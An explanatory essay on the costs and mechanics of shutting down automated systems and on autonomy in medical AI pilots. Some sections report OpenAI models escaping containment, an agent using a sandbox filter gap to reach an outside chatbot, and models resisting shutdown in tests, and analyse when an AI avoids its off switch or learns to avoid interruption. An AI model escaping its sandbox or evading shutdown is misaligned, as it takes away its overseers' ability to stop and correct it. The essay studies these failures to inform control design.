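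Companies differ in how they keep their workers alert. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts. Waymo retrains its agents every six months, partly with recordings of real events.

Training staff on one incident at a time doesn't prepare a support centre for hundreds of requests at once. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his coauthors want regulators to make companies take part in simulated emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. Koopman has suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. If Waymo took 100 cars out of service for a three-hour drill, it would lose about 240 rides. At $20 a ride, that is less than $5,000, plus the cost of the staff's time.

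## Shutting a system down

Waymo suspended its service about an hour after requests for help overwhelmed its staff in San Francisco, but cars that had already stopped kept blocking traffic. Halting a service is one step in a shutdown. Before that, a person or an automatic trigger has to detect the problem, and someone with the authority has to decide to stop. Afterwards, the system has to reach a safe state, and someone has to judge when it can run again.

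### How a shutdown works

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. An automatic trigger might halt the agent if it pays out more than $50,000 in an hour. The trigger works at any hour, but it responds only to problems that its designers foresaw. A clerk can spot a strange payment that breaks no rule, but only if the clerk looks at it.

The company also has to decide who may halt the agent. If only the finance director may do it, a clerk who finds a fault at 6 p.m. may have to wait until morning. Letting every clerk do it avoids that delay, but there will be more false stops. Toyota has a compromise on its assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to report a problem, but the line stops only if a team leader can't fix it in time.

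People outside the company may also hold this authority. For example, a regulator can suspend a robotaxi company's permit. The United States has not settled whether anyone outside the company should hold it for advanced AI. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that one bill in Congress would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown, while another would leave that power with the companies.

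An order to shut a system down has to reach every running copy, whoever gives it. Large models run in data centres around the world, and engineers design these so that no single failure can take the service down. Stan notes that this makes a model harder to switch off, and that its developer may not control all of the data centres.

Shutdown time is the time from a system's first harmful action to its last. It includes detecting the problem, deciding to stop the system and stopping it, so a faster switch helps little if nobody notices the problem for an hour.

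Stopping the invoice agent immediately may not be safe. If it halts after the bank has accepted a payment but before it has recorded that payment, it may pay the same invoice again when it restarts. It should therefore complete or cancel the current payment and save its place before stopping. Before restarting it, the company has to compare its records with the bank's, find the fault and test the repair.

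### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, got several of these steps wrong on August 1, 2012. A 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, describes what happened. A technician had copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. When the market opened, customers' orders accidentally activated old code that was still on the eighth. That code kept sending orders to the market because it did not register that the customers' orders had already been filled.

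Knight's system made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company reported a loss of about $440 million, or nearly $10 million a minute, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the company had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so staff tried to repair it while it was trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and the old code then began sending orders from those servers as well.

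Knight was still in danger after the orders stopped, because it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It needed $400 million from outside investors within days to survive, and later merged with a rival.

If Knight's losses built up evenly, an automatic cut-off after one minute would have saved the firm about $430 million. Its revenue in 2011 was about $1.4 billion, or roughly $850,000 per hour of trading. A similar firm that expected such an accident once in twenty years would save an average of $21.5 million a year with the cut-off. That would cover the revenue lost in about 25 one-hour false stops a year, though customers would probably leave before there were that many.

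The SEC already required trading firms to have controls that block faulty orders, and it fined Knight $12 million for breaking that rule. After the accident, regulators and exchanges pressed for "kill switches" that cut off a firm automatically when its trading passes a preset limit.

### When stopping is dangerous

Knight could have stopped trading at any moment without injuring anyone, but stopping a car on a motorway can be dangerous. A driver following at 65 miles an hour needs about 100 metres to react and brake, and so may hit a car that has halted in its lane just beyond a bend.

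It is sometimes safer to keep driving with a possible fault than to stop. As an invented example, suppose that stopping in a live lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious crash. Driving to the next exit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one if a sensor has really failed, and adds no risk if the alarm is false. If only one alarm in twenty is real, driving on carries a risk of 1 in 20,000, half the risk of stopping. Stopping is safer only if more than one alarm in ten is real. The right response therefore depends on how reliable the alarm is as well as how serious the fault is.

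A car that pulls onto the shoulder avoids most of the risk of stopping in traffic, but it needs working brakes, steering and sensors to get there. Engineers call a system *fail-safe* if it can simply stop when something breaks, and *fail-operational* if it has to keep working for a while. Fail-operational systems cost more because they need duplicates of critical parts, which may sit unused for years.

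An aircraft has to stay fail-operational, meaning able to keep working after a fault, until it lands. Switching off the autopilot is safe only if the pilots can take over, and they may not be ready. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected as designed. The crew misunderstood the situation and stalled the aircraft, which hit the ocean less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

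Shutting down a life-support device may be safe for only a short time. A patient who depends on a ventilator can suffer brain damage within minutes if it stops, so hospitals keep a hand-operated pump within reach. Some insulin pumps stop delivering insulin when the wearer's blood sugar falls too low. This is safe for a while, but a person with type 1 diabetes becomes dangerously ill after many hours without insulin. Early Medtronic pumps with this feature therefore resumed delivery after two hours if the wearer did not respond.

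### What a shutdown costs

The simplest cost is lost service. At $20 a ride, halting Waymo's whole fleet would cost about $48,000 an hour in fares.

False stops can cost more in total than correct ones because there may be many more of them. Suppose one in 10,000 runs of an AI agent develops a dangerous fault, and a monitor catches 95% of these faults but also flags 1% of healthy runs. In 10,000 runs, it stops an average of about 100 healthy runs and slightly less than one faulty run. If ending a run wastes $2,000 of work, the monitor saves money only if a fault would cost more than about $210,000.

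Pausing the run is much cheaper than ending it. If the system can save its work and wait while someone checks the alarm, and this costs $20, the monitor pays for itself when a fault would cost more than about $2,100. This assumes that the reviewer always recognises a real fault and that the system can resume where it stopped. A coding agent usually can, but a surgical robot may not be able to.

Restarting takes time even when the repair is quick, because somebody has to find out what the system did before it stopped. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customer records split between two places, and staff have to sort out the records before customers can log in again.

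A business that can't tolerate an interruption also has to pay for backup capacity. Suppose an AI system answers calls that would otherwise need 50 people on duty around the clock. Keeping all 50 on standby at $25 an hour would cost about $11 million a year and defeat the purpose of automating. Keeping five on standby for urgent calls would cost about $1.1 million a year, but all other callers would have to wait during a shutdown.

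Customers who depend on an AI system bear part of the cost of a shutdown. A shop that sells through an AI agent may lose a day's sales if the supplier switches the agent off. The shop may then pay for a second supplier, or use the agent only for work that can wait. A supplier that often stops its system, even for good reasons, will therefore find it harder to sell it for important work.

### OpenAI's pauses

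OpenAI twice halted parts of its research in 2026. In July, several of its models got around their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a response that included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. The company reviewed each piece of work before letting it resume. By mid-August, many pieces were still waiting for more secure computing environments, and the largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays", so it lost more work than the two-week pause suggests.

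The next incident began on September 20. An experimental agent in a sandbox was trying to answer a research question when it found a gap in the filter that was supposed to keep it offline. It used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to Stan, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not. Staff shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

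Under a rule OpenAI published in August, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts about it is false. The rule is sensible because uncertainty leads to a stop instead of a longer discussion. If the September alert was in this category, staff missed the deadline by two hours.

OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, reports that ChatGPT and the API stayed available. OpenAI therefore lost research time, but its customers' service was not interrupted. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with further changes to improve the model's behaviour. It therefore also lost work done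 before the incident.

Work resumed on October 1, after a pause of 11 days by the count in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI has not published the cost of the pause. For illustration, if 100,000 AI chips costing $3 an hour each all stood idle for 11 days, the waste would be about $79 million. The real waste may be smaller because a company can use the chips for other work, but delaying a product launch could cost more than the idle chips.

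When OpenAI restarted training, it barred internet access during training of its most advanced models and began a campaign to find weaknesses in its own research systems, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses by late October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document the safety of any such reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company expects to "hit pause" again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It will therefore have to plan for pauses as a regular expense.

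In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster switch. This central system connects all the work in which the company's research models produce output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. It could have replaced the automatic stop that failed in September. If staff had ordered a halt as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the agent would have lost its access after about 16 minutes instead of two hours and 40 minutes. If they had taken the full 30 minutes to decide, cutting off access would have taken about 43 minutes. Most of the remaining delay comes from detecting the problem and deciding what to do.

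Control Room also stops the models' output if Control Room itself fails. This prevents a broken switch from leaving the models running out of control, but every breakdown causes a false stop for the whole research programme. If the system worked 99.9% of the time, research would lose nearly nine hours a year. A laboratory could tolerate that, but the same design in a ventilator could kill the patient.

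Monitoring models for problems can use more computing power than is lost by pausing them. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. Over a year, that equals the computing those models would use in 73 days, whereas the two pauses together lasted about 25 days.

### The off-switch game

A shutdown mechanism may also fail because the AI system avoids it. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it can't reach the goal once it is switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would choose not to disable its off switch.

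In the game, a robot aims to do whatever is good for a human but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth nothing. Acting at once is worth, on average,

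0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

A perfect overseer would allow the good action and stop the bad one. Deferring to that person is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The robot therefore does better for the human by leaving the switch alone. Real overseers make mistakes and take time. If the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, and the delay costs *k*, deferring is worth

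0.9 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.1 × 50 × ε − k = 9 − 14ε − k

This beats acting at once as long as 14ε + k is less than 5.

| Overseer's error rate (ε) | Value of deferring, no delay cost | Value of deferring, delay costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Acting at once is worth 4, so the robot should defer to someone who is wrong a quarter of the time if the answer comes immediately, but not if waiting reduces the payoff by 2.

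The condition is a version of the break-even formula for checks. If the overseer catches a share *r* of bad actions and wrongly stops a share *f* of good ones, and *k* is the loss from waiting, deferring is better when 5*r* is greater than 9*f* + *k*. With the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers and no false stops, the overseer adds only 0.68, so a robot that cared only about the human's interests would act without asking if the loss from waiting were greater than that.

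The robot defers because it is uncertain. If it were certain that the action was worth +10, it would expect no gain from asking, and a loss if the human might be slow or mistaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build systems that are uncertain about what people want. If the overseer errs 10% of the time and the delay subtracts 0.5 from the payoff, the robot in the example defers only while it thinks the chance of harm is above about 3.3%.

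### Objections to the game

The original paper assumed that the robot's beliefs and the human's mistakes follow particular mathematical patterns. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) says these assumptions are usually unrealistic. It works out the robot's best choice for any pattern and shows that the choice depends on only five statistics. The result is more general, but the robot still has to know how often it and the human are wrong.

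Ryan Carey objected in "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" (2018) that a robot that is wrong about its own reliability may ignore the switch just when people need it. In the example, with the same overseer and delay, a robot that believes the chance of harm is 1% when it is really 10% acts at once. The human then gets 4 on average, instead of the 7.1 that deferring would have given.

Learning can remove a robot's incentive to defer to humans even if the robot makes no mistake. Once it has learned all it can about what the human wants, it has no further use for the human's decision. The alignment website Arbital calls this "the problem of fully updated deference". Losing that incentive does no harm if the robot has learned the right thing, but an off switch is mainly there in case it has learned the wrong thing.

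The basic game also assumes that the human knows whether the action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the human and the AI have different information, an AI that shares the human's aims may still do best by sometimes avoiding shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational. For example, the human may stop a safe action because they can't see the evidence that it is safe. Letting the two communicate never makes the best achievable result worse, but limited communication can make the AI defer less often. This matters for long, complicated tasks, where an agent may have read thousands of files that its supervisor has not.

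Assigning a value of zero to switching off suits a robot that can stand still, but stopping a car in traffic may do harm. Suppose the overseer errs 10% of the time and delay does no harm. The overseer then stops 18% of actions, including some good ones. If each stop reduces the value by 20, deferring to the overseer is worth 7.6 − 3.6 = 4, the same as acting at once. A better safe state therefore makes human control more valuable, because people can stop the system without causing much damage.

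The biggest assumption is that the robot's goal is to do what is good for the human. Developers don't know how to guarantee this, and an agent whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to treat a shutdown order as useful advice. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, so a shutdown switch should work without the model's cooperation.

### Learning from interruptions

During training, a system can learn to avoid shutdown even if it has no plan to do so. Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University studied this problem in "Safely Interruptible Agents" (2016), using the example of a robot that works indoors and outdoors.

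Suppose a robot earns 10 points a day for fetching boxes from a yard and 6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains on half of the days, and when it does, the owner switches the robot off and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Working in the yard therefore earns an average of 5 points a day, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The owner only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the place where it gets interrupted.

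Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning, a common training method, already has this property under certain conditions, because it values each move by the best moves that could follow, even if the owner then forces a different one. Sarsa, another method, learns from the moves that actually follow, including any the owner forces, so it needs a small change to be safely interruptible.

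The drawback is that the robot will keep going out in the rain and the owner will keep having to fetch it. The proof also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. A more capable system might work out from its instructions alone that it can't finish the job if someone switches it off.

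## How health care weighs autonomy against safety

Health care relies more on deciding beforehand who and what may treat a patient than on switching off AI systems that prove faulty. Only licensed professionals may prescribe most drugs, so software that prescribes by itself needs special permission. The maker of a medical device usually has to show a regulator that it works before selling it, whereas anyone can sell a coding agent. Insurers also pay only for services they recognise, so even an autonomous test that works well can earn nothing.

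Patients suffer from delays as well as mistakes. Suppose an AI system renews prescriptions, one renewal in a thousand is harmful, and a doctor who reviews them all catches 60% of the harmful ones. The review prevents six injuries per 10,000 renewals. But if waiting for the doctor leaves ten patients in 10,000 without their medicine long enough to cause similar injuries, the review does more harm than good.

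### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents this, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, which screens photographs of the eye for the disease without a doctor interpreting them. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

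Abràmoff and colleagues reported the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care clinics. Staff with no experience of eye imaging took the photographs after a short training course, and the software either referred the patient to a specialist or advised another test in a year. A specialist reading centre judged the same eyes from more detailed images. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software identified 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease (87%) and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both figures exceeded targets set before the trial.

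The AI test misses one case in eight, more than a good specialist would, but many patients never see a specialist. In a randomised trial of 164 young people with diabetes, everyone offered the AI test at their usual clinic took it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor went within six months (Wolf and colleagues, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, 2024). If 100 patients in each group had the disease and eye doctors caught 95% of the cases they saw, referral would find 21 of them and the AI test would find 87. The test helps only if patients then get treated, and 64% of those with an abnormal AI result went on to see a specialist. At that rate, about 56 of the 87 would see one, still far more than the 21 found by referral.

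The test can also save specialists' time. In a 2023 trial at an eye hospital in Bangladesh, Abràmoff and colleagues had the AI screen patients first on some days. On those days the clinic completed 1.59 patient visits per hour of specialist time, compared with 1.14 on other days. Abràmoff founded the company that sells the system, but the design of both trials limits how much his hopes could affect the results.

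American clinics had no dedicated billing code for an eye test read by software without a doctor until 2021, almost three years after the test was authorised. Medicare, the government's insurance programme for older people, set a national rate of about $45 per test in 2022. At that rate, a clinic that spent $15,000 a year on a camera and software would need to do about 330 tests a year, or six or seven a week, to cover the cost. A large diabetes clinic can easily do that many, but a small rural practice, whose patients may live furthest from an eye doctor, may not.

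Use of the test grew slowly. In *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu, James Zou and colleagues found 15,097 claims for AI eye tests of this kind in a national database of insurance claims up to June 2023. More than 30 million people in the United States have diabetes. Medical AI was most common in richer, urban areas with university hospitals, so permission to work without a doctor was not enough to bring the test to the people with the most to gain from it.

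### Breast screening with fewer readings

Most European breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Radiologists are scarce, and more than 99% of the women screened have no cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual two readings or to screening supported by AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists also saw the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas. A radiologist always decided whether to clear a woman or call her back for more tests.

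Hernström and colleagues published the screening results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, and Gommers and colleagues published the two-year follow-up in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
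| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

Screening in the AI group took 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Calling back 83 more women led to 76 more cancer diagnoses, so false alarms hardly rose.

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause illness, so finding more cancers is not always a benefit. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one. These tend to be aggressive, and some are tumours that the radiologists missed. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the true rate with AI could be anywhere from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the new method if they could rule out an increase of 20%, and they narrowly did. Nobody yet knows whether AI support reduces deaths from breast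 cancer.

At 50 readings an hour, the AI group needed about 970 fewer hours of radiologists' time. If an hour costs $200, that saves around $194,000, or less than $4 per woman, before paying for the software. Letting the AI clear the lower-scoring half of the mammograms with no human reader would save roughly another $2 per woman, but then nobody could catch a cancer the software missed. A programme with too few radiologists to screen everybody has a much better reason to take that last step than one short of money, which might gain little from it.

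### Clearing normal X-rays without a doctor

European regulators have allowed AI more autonomy with chest X-rays. In 2022, ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, obtained the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the European Union. It writes the final report on an X-ray if it is highly confident that nothing is wrong, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. Its operating domain therefore depends on its own confidence, a design close to the one that did best in the experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky.

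In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner and colleagues tested AI software on chest X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the X-rays to be abnormal, and the software flagged 1,090 of these (99.1%). The hospitals' original reports, written by radiologists during routine work, had caught 72%. For critical abnormalities, the software caught 616 of 617, while the original reports caught 93.5%.

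The software cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays and wrongly cleared ten abnormal ones, so radiologists would have had only about 8.5% fewer X-rays to read. About one in thirteen of the cleared X-rays were abnormal, because most patients in this hospital sample were ill. A clinic that X-rays healthy people for work permits would have more normal X-rays, so it would have fewer such mistakes and save more labour. MASAI saved much more work while keeping a radiologist for every patient, so a more autonomous system does not always save more labour.

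The UK's National Health Service uses a similar approach for skin cancer. A system called DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of suspicious moles and can discharge patients whose moles look benign. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, recommended its use for three years while hospitals collect more evidence.

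### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has let AI systems start work before there is much evidence about them, and has doctors check the results as they come in. A 2024 law created an office that can suspend state rules for a company for up to a year at a time. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews prescriptions, and the service started around the beginning of 2026.

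Suppose a patient's blood pressure tablets are running out. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle. The AI reads the label and checks it against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it can approve another 30, 60 or 90 days' supply. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. A patient or pharmacist can also ask for a doctor at any point. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* gives the price as $4, while a video visit with one of Doctronic's doctors cost $39 when the company applied.

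Doctronic's operating domain is a list of drugs that its AI may refill. The list attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, though news reports often give the number as 191. The state has since removed two drugs: flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that needs careful monitoring, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, which can be addictive. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* therefore lists 190, and excludes controlled substances, drugs for attention deficit disorder and anything injected. The AI may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

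Some of the remaining drugs can cause serious harm. Renewing the blood thinner apixaban for a patient who has begun to bleed could be fatal, but so could letting a patient at risk of a stroke run out of it. Sending every doubtful case to a doctor is therefore safe only if the doctor answers quickly.

### Oversight in stages

Doctronic's agreement reduces human supervision in three phases. In phase one, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the AI sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients directly to the pharmacy, and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the phase two review as a 10% sample, which contradicts the agreement.

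Phase one originally covered the first 250 patients in total. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state later changed this to require 250 renewals for each group of drugs and the office's approval before the move to phase two. This is an improvement, because 250 uneventful renewals of allergy tablets provide little evidence about blood thinners. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, doctors will have to approve at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list can advance.

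Even 250 renewals per group is a small sample. If doctors found no dangerous ones in a group, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Reviewing another 1,000 from that group without finding any would lower that upper limit to about 0.24%. These figures assume the doctors notice every dangerous renewal.

Phase three can't protect many individual patients. If doctors sample 10% of renewals and catch 60% of the harmful ones they see, they find 6% of all harmful renewals, and by then the patient may already have taken the drug. Sampling can show whether the error rate has changed, but at low volumes a change could take months to appear.

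The phases matter commercially because a doctor's review can cost more than the renewal fee. If a doctor costs $150 an hour and spends two minutes on a renewal, the review costs $5, so Doctronic loses a dollar on every $4 renewal before paying for anything else. If doctors review only 10% of renewals, the average cost falls to 50 cents per renewal. Doctronic can therefore offer a cheap service only if the state eventually lets it stop reviewing most renewals, which gives it a strong reason to show that its AI is ready.

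### What the first results show

Doctronic's doctors reviewed the first five months of cases. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of them, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Including these second reviews, a doctor agreed with 97% of the AI's renewal recommendations. The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor, and the reviewers judged 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

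Out of a thousand requests, the AI would therefore approve 720 and refer 280. The first doctor would question about 65 of the approvals, and about 22 would still be in doubt after the second doctor had looked. About 87 of the referrals would be unnecessary. That is about four unnecessary referrals for every doubtful approval, so the doubtful approvals are the bigger problem only if each does, on average, more than four times as much harm as an unnecessary referral. That seems likely for a blood thinner but not for a hay fever tablet.

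The 97% agreement rate overstates the AI's reliability. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had disagreed with a renewal, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and relied on the information its AI had collected. That information could miss an abnormal kidney test, because a patient may forget to mention it and a photograph of a pill bottle won't show it.

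The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' existing medical records. It compares the AI's information with what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because clinicians often renew without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic's proposal points out. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the state's medical board, lists better record access and outside validation of the company's data among the planned changes.

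According to the same presentation, doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. If so, 91% may be close to the highest score any system could get, and trying to raise it further would mean copying one doctor's habits. But a doctor and an AI can agree on a bad renewal, especially if they have the same incomplete information.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that neither Doctronic nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. An outside team that tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. In its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases.

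Those benefits are the main justification for the pilot. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that patients not taking their medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions. A renewal service cannot prevent all of those deaths, since that 30% includes people who can't afford their drugs. To measure the service's effect, the state would need to know how many users would otherwise have missed doses and how many would have called their doctor.

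Pavelle's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious decisions. That would help patients who waited for no reason, but unless the AI also gets better at telling cases apart, it will approve more unsuitable renewals too. The change would also save the company money. If a doctor spends five minutes on each referral, referrals cost an average of $3.50 per request, and removing the unnecessary ones would save more than a dollar of that. The state says it writes its agreements so that companies gain nothing by referring fewer cases, but this is hard to believe because the service charges only $4 and doctors are its most expensive input.

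### The doctors' objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that patients who miss this reassessment may stay on the wrong treatment for years.

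The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The state could also cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a good case against immediate suspension, since no patient was yet relying on the AI alone, but it doesn't show that later phases will be safe, which was the board's larger worry. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

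In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe. It said that the AI's agreement with doctors does not prove safety, and asked for studies of whether the AI misses important problems, makes medication errors or serves some groups of patients worse than others. It also warned of automation bias among the reviewing doctors and asked who is accountable when a patient is harmed.

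Utah has partly answered the last question. A licensed doctor's name goes on every prescription, the company must carry insurance, and patients can still sue. But the agreement protects the named doctor from professional discipline for relying on the AI, as long as the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. A prescription may therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at the case and whose licence is not at risk.

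The objections are stronger against a rapid expansion than against phase one. So far the state has moved slowly. According to Fierce Healthcare, doctors were still approving every renewal about seven months after the pilot began, even though Doctronic advertises its AI as authorized to renew prescriptions without a physician's involvement. The agreement's original term ended in October 2026, and Doctronic needs a new decision from the state to continue.

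### Psychiatric drugs and acne

Utah has since applied the same method to riskier tasks. Legion Health's AI, which renews some psychiatric prescriptions, must match a clinician's decision in more than 98% of the first 250 cases and 99% of the next 1,000, TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports. Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no minimum results. Doctronic's early results would have missed Legion's first threshold even with the second doctor's help, if the state counts matching decisions the same way for both companies.

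A high pass mark may be misleading. If two doctors agree on only about 91% of a set of cases, an AI can't reach 98% agreement just by being as good as a doctor. To reach it, the company has to restrict the service to easy cases, which would make it safer but less useful, or use reviewers who seldom object, which would make it look safer than it is.

On October 5, 2026, another company, Nolla Health, announced that its AI had permission to write first prescriptions for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). Patients send photographs of their face and answer questions, and the AI chooses from treatments that doctors have approved in advance. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin. Children, pregnant or breastfeeding women and people with severe acne can't use it.

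Writing a first prescription is harder than renewing one, because no doctor has already made the diagnosis. Acne is a sensible place to start, since a wrong cream usually causes irritation at worst and the patient can stop using it. In the break-even formula, the state has accepted a higher chance of error, *p*, in exchange for a much smaller harm, *L*.

In the first stage, two independent doctors must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy, according to the state's published answers about the pilot. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes approval by only one doctor, with 100 patients in this stage and 500 in the next. The comparison below of the three pilots' later stages uses the state's terms for Doctronic and Nolla, and TechRepublic's report for Legion.

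| | Doctronic | Legion | Nolla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renewals | Psychiatric renewals | First acne prescriptions |
| Prior approval | 250 renewals in each drug group | First 250 requests | Every case in stage one, by two doctors |
| Review of cases afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 cases | Weekly |
| Long-term sampling | 5–10% a month | Sampling, plus audits after incidents | At least 10% a month |
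| Agreement needed to advance | No figure set | Over 98%, then 99% | At least 95%, with no missed exclusions |

If each of Nolla's two doctors spends three minutes on a case at $150 an hour, the first prescription costs $15 to review, which equals three months of subscription fees. The company can afford this for a few hundred patients as a cost of entering the market.

Nolla's pilot also has a well-designed shutdown mechanism. The company must report a severe injury, data breach or critical failure to the state within 24 hours. Autonomous prescribing then stops and doctors go back to reviewing every case, so patients can still get treatment, although more slowly. The mechanism works only if the company keeps enough doctors available to take over, which becomes more expensive as the service grows.

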